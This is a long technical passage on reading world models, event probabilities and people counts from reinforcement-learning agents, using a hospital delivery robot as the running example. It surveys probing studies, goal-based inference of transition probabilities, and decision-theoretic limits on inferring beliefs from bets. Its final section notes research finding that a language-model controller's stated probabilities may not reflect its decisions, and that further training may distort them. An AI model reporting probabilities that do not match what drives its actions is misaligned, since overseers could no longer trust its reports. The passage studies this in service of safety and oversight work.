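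| Fact about the square | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 × 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 × 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1 × 1 probe on the raw observation predicted "never" almost everywhere and scored zero on three of the four directions. Adding the neighbouring squares doubled its score but helped the probes on the agent's activations much less. The agent evidently stores most of the information about a square in the activations for that square.

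The comparison slightly favors the agent because the raw-observation probe received only a small patch of the board, while the network had already gathered information from the whole board into each square's 32 numbers. The gap shows that the network had computed something about future routes, but not that the same facts would be hard for another program to compute from the full board.

Bush and colleagues also fitted new probes to the agent after every million training steps, up to 50 million. Most of the improvement came early in training. This partly substitutes for an untrained-network control, but the agent's behaviour was also changing, and its early moves may have been harder to predict.

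One of their negative results is relevant to counting people. Probes with 10,240 weights, fitted to an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, did only somewhat better than probes on the raw observation. The agent stored its future moves as a route on the board and apparently not as a list. Similarly, a probe for "number of people in the corridor" could fail even if the latent state contains the information, because "occupied" might be easy to read at each place.

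### Making the agent take the longer route

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations for the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

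For walking routes, this worked in 95, 90 and 99 per cent of cases at layers 1, 2 and 3. Random vectors of similar size worked in about 30 per cent. For box routes, the rates were 56, 73 and 81 per cent, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent for random vectors. The random results varied widely between sets of vectors, but the difference at layer 3 is large enough to leave little doubt that the agent uses this information.

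An intervention can also fail because the added vector is too small to change the behaviour, or so large that it pushes the activations outside the range the network can handle. The choice of layer also matters, because the best layer for reading a fact may be a poor place to change it. In a similar agent with nine layers, the probes for box pushes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions on box routes worked far better at layer 6.

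The probe's output for "a box will leave this square" can be read as the probability that this happens before the episode ends. But F1 depends only on which label is most likely, so a probe that always gave the right label a probability of 0.6 would score as well as one that gave it 0.99. Anyone who wants to use these outputs as probabilities would still have to measure their calibration.

### Ball and paddle in two world models

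Sokoban gives the agent a symbol for each square, whereas a robot has to work from camera images. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models that predict the next image of an Atari game. IRIS compresses each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next image's symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise.

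Zhang fitted linear probes to 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong and took the true positions from each game's memory. The probes were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The table gives the best layer's results for Breakout.

| Probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
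| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect paddle result is less informative than the ball result, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. The paddle is a large bar that moves along one line, so a weighted sum of pixels is enough to locate it. The ball is small and can be almost anywhere. Probes on the raw pixels and on the untrained model both fail to locate it, so training must help make its position readable from the activations.

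Linear probes were much less accurate for the ball's vertical position. An R² of 0.58 means that their typical error was √0.42, or 65 per cent, of the error from always guessing the average height. Non-linear probes raised R² only to 0.59 for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND, so the probes' linearity was not the main problem. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes reached 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball. A probe that can locate a large object in a plain scene therefore may not be able to locate a small one in a cluttered scene.

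Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. The evidence is weaker than in the Sokoban experiment, because a larger shift in almost any direction might change the predictions more, and Zhang did not test random directions for comparison. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed. A more convincing test would shift the activations towards "ball further left" and check whether the ball appears further left in the next predicted image.

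### Flags and hidden boxes

Other experiments probed agents in multiplayer games, where information about the other players helps an agent win. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a 3D video game, using only the screen image and the game points. They then fitted a linear probe for each of 200 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", with answers taken from the game engine.

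The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored an AUC of 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained by simple self-play. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the fact is true than to a random case where it is false, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The stronger agent therefore had more readable information about the flags. Because the control was another agent, the comparison does not show how much a probe could have read directly from the screen.

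Jaderberg and colleagues also found neurons that each corresponded to a single fact. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after about 45,000 games, but one neuron carried it by about 200,000 games. An engineer can read a fact from such a neuron without a probe, but still needs labelled examples to find the neuron.

Yes-or-no facts can also give a count. If separate probes estimate the chances of at least one person, at least two people and so on, the expected count is the sum of these chances. For example, if the chances are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and there can't be a fourth person, the expected count is 1.4. Subtracting neighbouring chances gives the probability of each count: 0.1 for nobody, 0.5 for one person, 0.3 for two and 0.1 for three.

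A test in OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) comes closer to counting people the robot can't see. The researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. They then held an agent in place while six boxes moved left or right and disappeared behind a wall. They froze the agent's policy and trained a classifier on its recurrent state to predict, long after the last box had disappeared, how many had gone to each side.

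The fully trained hide-and-seek agent did slightly worse on this test than an agent trained to seek out situations it had rarely encountered. But the researchers also tested versions of the hide-and-seek agent saved at six stages of training. The earliest version, from when the agents only chased and ran away, did extremely well, far better than any later version and better than all the comparison agents. It lost this ability later in training, as the agents learned to build shelters and use ramps.

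This result shows a risk in supplying a person count by probing. The game rewarded staying hidden or finding the other side, neither of which required keeping count of boxes. Information that the rewards do not require can disappear from one stage of training to the next, even as the agent gets better at its task. The test was also easier than a hospital corridor would be, because the agents received each visible object as a separate entry with its position instead of having to find it in an image.

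### Predicting events from inside the agent or by simulation

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared activations with simulation as sources of event probabilities. They held a trained Sokoban policy fixed and used a horizon of five steps. The event was the agent standing on a particular empty square that the researchers had painted blue and that had no effect on the game.

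The predictor was a neural network much larger than a linear probe. As a control, Chung and colleagues gave the same predictor only the current board and the agent's action. For MuZero, they added the sequence of moves the agent had examined most often in its search. With 50,000 training steps, the predictor then got all five next actions right in 87 per cent of cases, up from 40 per cent without the sequence. The sequence also clearly improved prediction of the event. This MuZero differed slightly from the one described earlier in that its world model had an extra loss for predicting the raw board, including the blue square.

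The results were worse for two agents without a world model, one with the recurrent design that Bush and colleagues studied and one of a standard type called IMPALA. Their activations moderately improved predictions of actions but not of the event. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the blue square because it did not affect the reward. That can only be part of the explanation, because the predictor also received the board, which showed the square. The predictor also compressed the activations for the whole board into one short vector, which may have made it hard to recover the agent's route at a particular square.

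Simulation worked much better for these two agents. Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model, ran the agent inside it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. Predictions of both actions and events were then better than those made from MuZero's plans. The game is deterministic and the world model was almost perfect, so the simulated run was nearly identical to the real one.

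They then made the world model less accurate in three ways, by shrinking its network, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, and displaying the agent up to one step from its true position. Action predictions based on the agent's internal plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation, because an agent can follow a plan even if the plan rests on a poor forecast. Neither method was consistently better at predicting events. A delivery robot would operate in conditions closer to these harder ones. To simulate it, the engineers would also need a world model that produces the camera images its policy takes as input, and Chung and colleagues warn that this may not be practical for tasks such as driving.

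### From one ball to an unknown number of people

Breakout normally has one ball, so one output for its horizontal position is enough. A corridor can contain any number of people, and adding more position outputs does not solve the problem. Suppose a probe has two outputs for two people standing 2 and 8 metres away, and the labels list their distances in random order. Each output's target is 2 in half of the examples and 8 in the other half, so the mean squared error is smallest when the probe puts both people at 5 metres. Listing the nearest person first removes this ambiguity, but the number of outputs still limits how many people the probe can represent.

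A better method is to ask the same question at every location. If the latent state keeps the layout of the scene, as the Sokoban agent's does, one probe can take the activations gᵢ at each location i and return the probability pᵢ that a person is there. The expected count is then

E[N] = Σᵢ pᵢ

This has no built-in maximum and holds whether or not people's positions are independent, as in the example with three places. If the latent state is a single vector without a layout, the engineers need separate weights for each location and examples of people standing at each one.

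Double counting is the most obvious problem. If a porter stands across the border between two locations, a probe trained to detect any part of a person may return 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, for a total of 1.7 people. Labeling each person only at the location that contains a single agreed point, such as the midpoint between the feet, fixes this. An uncertain probe can then return 0.5 for each location, which correctly sums to 1.

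A recurrent agent can also cause double counting over time. If a visitor leaves the camera's view and reappears elsewhere, the latent state may still contain the old position as well as the new one. A yes-or-no probe undercounts when two people share a location, because it adds at most 1 per location. In a layout based on the camera image, a queue of people leading away from the robot could fall into a few locations. The engineers can reduce this error by having the probe predict the number of people at each location.

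Small errors also add up across locations, so a count needs a much lower error rate per location than a map that people only glance at. In a layout with 400 locations, a probe that returns 0.01 for every empty location would give an expected count of 4 in an empty corridor. Even the very accurate Sokoban probes made such errors. At layer 2, the 1 × 1 probe wrongly predicted a future push on about 0.6 per cent of the squares that no box would leave again. If a board has 58 such squares, that is roughly one false push for every three boards.

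Whether a probe learns to count hidden people depends on its labels. If human annotators label camera images, they will mark the place behind an open door as empty, and the probe will learn to count only visible people. Labels from a simulator can include a nurse behind the door. If the robot saw her go in, its recurrent state may contain that fact, and the probe can learn to read it. If she was there before the robot arrived, the probe can at best return how often somebody stands behind such a door.

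### Direct tests of counting

The most direct tests of counts, from 2026, used other kinds of networks. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) probed four vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The main test images showed one to nine objects on a white background. A probe that returned the count as a single number, using wₖ · g + bₖ with only one set of weights, was unreliable. Probes with a separate set of weights for each count had average F1 scores above 0.8 and were nearly perfect on the largest model.

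The difference probably arises because the probes require different structure in the activations. A single-number probe works only if each added object shifts the activations by the same amount in the same direction. A probe with separate weights for each count can handle any arrangement of counts that linear scores can tell apart. But a probe with nine possible answers cannot return 12, even when 12 people are in the corridor. Adding up probabilities for separate locations avoids that limit.

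El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried to correct a model's wrong counts by pushing its activations away from the probe's weights for the wrong count and towards those for the true one. Within a range of strengths, this raised accuracy on all four sets of test images, while pushing them in random directions lowered it. The method requires the right answer in advance, so it cannot serve as a counting function, but the results show that the models' answers depend on the information the probes found.

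*RepProbe* (2026) carried out a similar test on videos of repeated actions, with counts from 1 to 20. The researchers trained a probe on the final-layer activations from which the model produces its answer, then tested it on clips from source videos it had not been trained on. The probe could read the count from these activations even though the models often answered wrongly. Among the number words from "one" to "twenty", one model gave "fifteen" the highest probability regardless of the video.

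These models did not learn to act by trial and error. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) describes a robot whose network the researchers trained to count. They found units that responded to particular numbers, and similar numbers had similar activations. This is evidence about how a network represents a count when it is trained to count. The hide-and-seek test is more relevant to a robot trained only to deliver parcels, and its results were mixed.

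### Has the probe learned the concept itself?

A probe learns from labels, so it may have learned to recognise people itself instead of finding a concept the agent already had. A common reply is that the probe is too simple for that. A Sokoban probe with 160 weights can hardly work out a route across the board from the contents of one square. El-Shangiti and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that their simple probes did about as well as one with an extra layer of 512 units.

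Even a simple probe can compute an easy fact itself, as the Breakout paddle shows, and a count can be an easy fact. Suppose the latent state has an entry for each location that is 1 if somebody is there and 0 if not. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each entry returns the exact count, although the agent may never have added the entries together. The raw-observation control would not reveal that the probe is doing the addition, because the probe still relies on the agent to recognise the people.

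An intervention can help separate the two cases. The engineers could raise the entry for a place in the robot's path, and then the entry for a place well away from it. If the robot acts on the total number of people, both changes should have the same effect. If only the first makes it slow down, the robot is responding to the person in its way, and the count exists only in the probe's output.

A program can use an accurate count of the people in the corridor whether the agent or the probe did the addition. But someone who wants to explain why the robot slowed down, or to change its behaviour by changing the count, needs to know that the robot itself uses the count.

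A more serious problem for both purposes is that the probe may have found something that merely accompanies people. Bush and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they probed an agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. They found little sign of the approach directions that had worked in Sokoban, and after some experimenting they probed for facts about the next 16 steps instead. They concluded that even these were probably only correlates of whatever the agent used to plan.

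In the hospital, a probe labelled "person ahead" might instead detect that the robot is about to slow down. It would still be accurate as long as the robot slowed only for people. The engineers can check by testing the probe in a corridor that has no people but is blocked by a trolley, and in one where people stand close by but out of the robot's way. If the probe's output follows the robot's speed in these tests, they need to add such cases to the training examples and fit the probe again.

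## Working out probabilities from the agent's choices

Probes require access to the agent's activations. An engineer who can observe only the agent's actions may still be able to work out probabilities if the agent accepts goals as an input. The engineer offers the agent a choice between two goals whose chances of success depend on one unknown probability, and the agent's choice shows whether that probability is above or below a known threshold. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that this works for any agent that is competent at enough goals, whatever its design or training. The method gives the probabilities of single transitions, from which an engineer can calculate event probabilities, but it does not give the number of people.

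### A choice between two goals

The delivery robot's designers trained it on one fixed reward, so it is not a goal-conditioned agent. Suppose the hospital buys a second robot that accepts goals such as "go to the pharmacy, then return to the charger". Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and each sub-goal names a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also list alternative sequences, and the robot needs to complete only one of them.

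Real agents do not achieve every goal as often as possible, so Richens and colleagues measure competence by a failure rate δ. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem assumes that this holds for every goal up to a given depth, and that the agent observes the full state and does not choose at random. The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a way of getting from any state to any other.

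Suppose the corridor has double doors with an unreliable push button, and the engineers want to know the probability p that the doors open when the robot presses it. They start the robot at its charger and give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left, then go to the doors, press the button and have the doors open, or it can turn right, then do the same and have them stay shut. If an optimal robot turns left, p is at least 0.5. The turn doesn't affect the doors and only shows which alternative the robot is pursuing. The engineers need only this first action, so they can read it from the network's output without letting the robot move.

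With a single press, the engineers can learn only whether p is above or below 0.5. To estimate p more precisely, they extend both alternatives to n presses, with the doors closing again after each opening. Turning left now commits the robot to having the doors open at most k times, and turning right to more than k times. The engineers repeat the query with increasing values of k. At first "more than k" is the easier alternative, but once k reaches the median number of openings, "at most k" is at least as easy, and an optimal robot switches from right to left. The median is always within 1 of np, so k/n at the switch is close to p.

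### A worked example with ten presses

Suppose n is 10 and the true probability is 0.3. The number of openings then follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chances in the table. In the last two columns, the robot chooses between exactly r openings and exactly r + 1, a variant introduced by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *World Models in Pieces*.

| k or r | At most k | More than k | Exactly r | Exactly r + 1 |
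|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.267 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.103 |

In the original version, an optimal robot first chooses "at most k" at k = 3. Richens and colleagues give two formulas for the estimate. Their algorithm returns (k − ½)/n, which is 0.25 here, while the proof of their general error bound uses k/n, which is 0.3. The difference shrinks as n grows, but it matters for ten presses because an optimal robot can switch at 3 only if p is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and 0.25 is just outside that range.

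In the variant, the robot first chooses the lower number at r = 3. Exactly r + 1 openings are more likely than exactly r whenever p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). Choosing the higher number at r = 2 therefore shows that p is at least 3/11, and choosing the lower one at r = 3 shows that p is at most 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, (3 + 0.5)/11, or about 0.32. The algorithm in the paper's main text is the one to implement, because the detailed version in the appendix subtracts 1 from r at the switch, which would give 0.23 here, below the range.

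### Error bounds, attempts and depth

Each press adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the doors and pressing the button and one for the result. With the first turn, n attempts make a goal of depth D = 2n + 1, so ten presses have a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues use the letter n for depth in their theorem but for attempts in the proof and the algorithms. With separate letters, the bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ))) = √(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

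where p̂ is the estimate. For an optimal agent, ten attempts and p = 0.3, the bound is √(0.21/10), or about 0.145. Someone who mistook the 10 for a depth would get 0.216. Halving the bound takes four times as many attempts, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 2,100 attempts, or a depth of 4,201. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Lu and colleagues proved a different bound for their variant, which holds for δ below 0.5:

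|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

Their theorem describes n as the goal depth, but the proof shows that n is the number of attempts. In the example, the bound is 0.045 for an optimal agent and 0.083 for δ = 0.1. The bound's second term does not shrink as n grows, so for δ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the original bound becomes tighter after about 300 attempts.

The two meanings of n also affect the published comparison. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, Lu and colleagues report a bound of about 0.007, compared with more than 0.053 for the original formula. But with 100 attempts the original bound can't exceed 0.050 for any p, so they must have entered the number of attempts where the formula requires the depth. This error makes the original bound look about 40 per cent looser than it is, though their own bound is still several times tighter in this case.

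### Short-sighted agents reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also proved that the method cannot work on an agent that pursues only goals it must achieve at the next step. Such an agent picks the action most likely to succeed. If an optimal robot of this kind drives forward when its goal is to be through the doorway at the next step, its choice shows only that driving forward is at least as likely to succeed as waiting. The two probabilities could both be 0.9 or both be 0.001.

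The proof generalises this example. Suppose the probability of reaching each next state is the same whichever action the agent takes. Then every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of p from 0 to 1. No procedure can narrow that range by observing only the choices.

Longer goals avoid this problem because the first action can serve purely as a signal. The robot turns left or right, and both alternatives then depend on the same button, so in choosing a direction it compares p with 1 − p, or one number of openings with another. A short-sighted agent cannot use its first action this way, because that action is also its only attempt.

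### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures, and the length at which it switched gave the estimate. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

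| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and for every amount of experience, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low for the better-trained agents. It fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 4 per cent. Apparently, an agent can fail completely at a few goals while most of the estimates remain accurate.

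Longer goals stopped helping after a depth of about 100, probably because the agents' knowledge was limited. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action gives 100 observations of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error that remained, so the queries seem to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

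This test was easy in one important way, because the agents planned with an explicit world model, although the query program could not see it. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model it is known to have. The theorem does not establish whether a deep network trained without a world model would be competent enough at such goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

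*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies and to agents that, like the delivery robot, do not observe the full state.

For a random policy, the engineers check which first action is more probable at each k. This check requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half of the time, because exactly one of the two must happen. That is at least half of the best possible rate at every k, so the agent satisfies δ = 0.5 although its choices contain no information about p. The error bound is also looser. For ten attempts with p = 0.3, it is 0.32 even if δ is zero, which is of little use. With 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.2, it is about 0.02.

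The same bound holds when the agent can't observe the full state, even if every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline. A robot that moves at random will eventually press the button in front of the closed doors, and each such press opens them with probability p. Random movement achieves these goals as often as any other strategy, so the only decision that matters is the first turn, which depends on p.

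The result requires goals that refer to the true state, including parts the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. To train it on such goals, the designers would need a simulator or some other source of information about the hidden state. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to observations, because in a world where everything looks the same, an agent could be optimal without information about any transition probability. The result may also fail if the agent is penalised for taking a long time.

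A third extension makes the goals much simpler. With ten presses there are 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, and each goal in the original method lists all of them, divided between the two turns. Cifuentes proved that a run of successes and a run of failures are enough. If p is 0.3, an optimal robot will prefer three failures in a row (0.343) to one success (0.3), but one success to four failures (0.240). These two choices alone show that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

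### Guarantees for single transitions

Lu and colleagues object to the assumption that one failure rate applies to every goal. They proved that if an agent is not optimal and chooses its actions based only on the goal and the present state, no failure rate below 1 can hold for it at every depth, because any shortfall compounds with repetition. Suppose the robot achieves some goal 95 per cent as often as the best policy would. If a longer goal requires achieving the first one 14 times, returning to the start each time, the robot will succeed at most 0.95¹⁴ times as often as the best policy, which is less than half as often. With enough repetitions, the ratio falls below any chosen level.

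Richens and colleagues observed that for any δ below 1, the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the depth grows. Lu and colleagues' result means that a non-optimal agent of this kind can't keep δ fixed for all goals as the depth grows. But it can still do so for the few goals the method uses, because the proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at only about n goals for each transition.

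Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time instead of assuming the agent is competent everywhere. Each choice between r and r + 1 openings sets a limit on p, and they relax this limit to allow for a failure rate of δ. In the example with ten presses, δ = 0.1 widens the range for p from 0.27–0.36 to 0.25–0.39. They certify a transition if the true p satisfies all these relaxed limits, and their error bound applies only to certified transitions.

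Few transitions pass this test. In another environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with n = 100, only 7.3 per cent of the sampled transitions passed at δ = 0.01, and 29.2 per cent at δ = 0.10. Lu and colleagues also built a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

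Results from an Atari-based setting are harder to reconcile with the theory. At δ = 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 with n = 10 to 0.053 with n = 100. The theorem allows an error of at most 0.008 for a certified transition with n = 100. Either the reported average includes uncertified transitions, or this setting violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

A more basic drawback for anyone who wants to learn p is that the test requires the true p, or a good estimate of it, as an input. The test is better suited to auditing an agent in a simulator, where the engineers know the probabilities and want to find out which ones the agent's behaviour reflects.

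### From transitions to collisions

To calculate the probability of contact within H steps, the engineers need to know the probability of every transition the robot might make on the way and which states count as contact. They can then apply the recursion for event probabilities step by step. Lu and colleagues proved that the resulting error can be up to H times the largest single-step error, measured as the greatest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of any set of next states. If the largest single-step error is 0.03, a forecast over 20 steps could be wrong by as much as 0.6, although errors will usually cancel to some extent.

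The method also starts from a finished list of states, and the goals have to be defined in terms of those states. It provides no way to discover that some of the states contain people. If the list records how many people are in each part of the corridor, whoever made it has already solved the counting problem. If it consists of camera images, the engineers would recover the probability of one image following another, but would still need a detector to find people in the images.

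Even a crude list soon becomes too long. Dividing the corridor into 12 places, each occupied or empty, with the robot in one of them, gives 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 states. With four actions, there are almost 10 billion combinations of state, action and next state. Most of these transitions are impossible, and the engineers could query only the few they care about, but they would have to know in advance which ones matter.

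Rare events are also hard to estimate. If the chance of contact is 0.001 per attempt, the most likely result of ten attempts is no contact. The median number of contacts stays at zero until there are 693 attempts, which takes a goal of depth 1,387. With shorter goals, an optimal agent makes the same choices whether contact is rare or impossible. The variant with exact numbers needs 1,000 attempts. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate need not have learned such transitions at all.

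Finally, the robot has to be able to return to the starting state after each attempt. A door can be closed again, but a broken hip does not heal before the next step, and a death is permanent. An irreversible event allows only one attempt, which would show whether its probability is above or below one half. The repeated-attempt method therefore does not work for many of the events that safety rules cover, such as a fall in the number of people alive.

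### The environment's probabilities or the agent's

Richens and colleagues set out to recover the environment's true probabilities, and an agent's choices reveal these only to the extent that it is competent. If the agent is mistaken, its choices reflect the mistake. Suppose the robot treats p as 0.1 when it is really 0.3, and otherwise chooses perfectly. With ten presses it switches at k = 1, so k/n is 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem, because when k is 1 the robot chooses an alternative with a 15 per cent chance of success over one with an 85 per cent chance. Its failure rate is therefore at least 82 per cent, and the bound then allows an error of 0.35, which is more than the actual error of 0.2.

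An engineer who reads the 0.1 as the agent's own estimate must also assume that the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. Richens and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. The assumption may be false, since an agent may have accurate information but plan badly. In that case, a probe might find information that the agent's choices don't reflect.

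Choices alone cannot show which of these is true. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour would count as competent under some false model of the environment. A robot that turns the wrong way at the charger could be planning badly, or planning well with a wrong model of the doors. An engineer who wants a reliable forecast of collisions therefore has to compare the recovered probabilities with what happens in the corridor.

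### When the worth of an outcome depends on the state

Decision theorists faced a similar problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences between bets satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is equally valuable whatever happens. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of an expert who believes a candidate will win an election but considers that outcome so disastrous that no winnings would console her. She has no reason to bet on it, so someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would be misled.

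A standard example comes from letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann. Mr Smith's wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose he believes it has an 80 per cent chance of success, and money would be worth half as much to him if she died. To him, a bet that pays x if she lives and y if she dies is worth 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.5y, or 0.8x + 0.1y. Someone who valued money equally in both cases, and put her chances at 8 in 9, would rank all such bets in the same order. Savage's method would therefore give Mr Smith's belief as 89 per cent.

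An observer can detect some changes in what prizes are worth to an agent because they make the agent's choices inconsistent. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that a prize of x would be worth only √x to him. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event with a 10 per cent chance that occurs only if his wife lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death, which has a 50 per cent chance in this version (0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of 9, he would bet on her death instead (1.5 against 0.9). When his wife's death simply halves the worth of every prize, his choices are consistent, so an observer can't detect the change from them.

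*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that when there are two possible states, one can assign them any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and still match the person's preferences by rescaling the worth of outcomes in each state. One can tell from the person's choices whether they fit some account in which an outcome is worth the same in both states, but not whether that account is true.

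The method of Richens and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because the engineers set the goals. Success counts fully whichever way the robot achieves it, and the assumption of competence rules out other motives. That assumption may be wrong for a robot trained to avoid people. Suppose that driving through a crowded doorway has a 0.3 chance of brushing against someone, and the robot gives only half weight to the alternative that requires more than k contacts in ten attempts. It will switch to the alternative that requires at most k contacts at k = 2, because the chance of at most two contacts (0.383) is more than half the chance of more than two (0.617). The robot's aversion to contact therefore lowers the estimate k/n from 0.3 to 0.2.

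Betting is also more complicated when the bettor can influence the result. A robot that bet that a corridor would stay free of collisions could win by standing still. According to Baccelli, the economist Jacques Drèze anticipated this problem, now known as moral hazard, in 1961. The goals that Richens and colleagues use prevent it for a single transition, because they fix the state and the action of every attempt.

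Economists have proposed ways to separate beliefs from worth. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added the requirement that a person's actual preferences be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this hypothetical set is arbitrary, so the resulting beliefs are not unique, whereas another system by Karni and Schmeidler does give a unique answer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that can't be observed in choices, such as which bets Mr Smith would prefer if his wife's chances were not what he believes. Nobody can observe that choice, but he could be asked about it.

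## Asking an agent that uses language

Suppose the hospital replaces the delivery robot's controller with a language model, a network that writes text one short piece (a token) at a time. Its makers first trained it to predict human writing and then used reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. The model receives camera images and written instructions and drives the robot by writing commands such as "slow down". The engineers can ask it how many people an action would affect and how likely the robot is to touch someone.

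The model will usually answer with a number, but that number is another output of the network, not a measurement of whatever makes the robot slow down. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Writing "0.02" and writing "slow down" are therefore both actions, and training can improve one without improving the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that a model's stated probabilities may have no connection with its decisions, and that further training may teach it to state distorted probabilities.

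### How to ask

The engineers should first make the question specific enough that they can check the answer. "Is it safe to go on?" is too vague, so they could instead ask, "If the robot drives forward now and then follows its usual policy, what is the probability that it touches a person within 20 steps?" If they ask how many people an action affects, they must define "affect", for example as making someone step aside, and name another action for comparison.

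They should then ask the question in several wordings, each in a new conversation, and ask related questions to see whether the answers are consistent with the rules of probability. Finally, they should compare the answers with the robot's choices and with what happens in the corridor.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.08 that the robot will touch someone and, in another conversation, 0.97 that it will touch nobody. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, but these sum to 1.05. If the model bet at these probabilities, it would pay 0.08 for a ticket worth 1 if the robot touches someone and 0.97 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost 1.05 and return 1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

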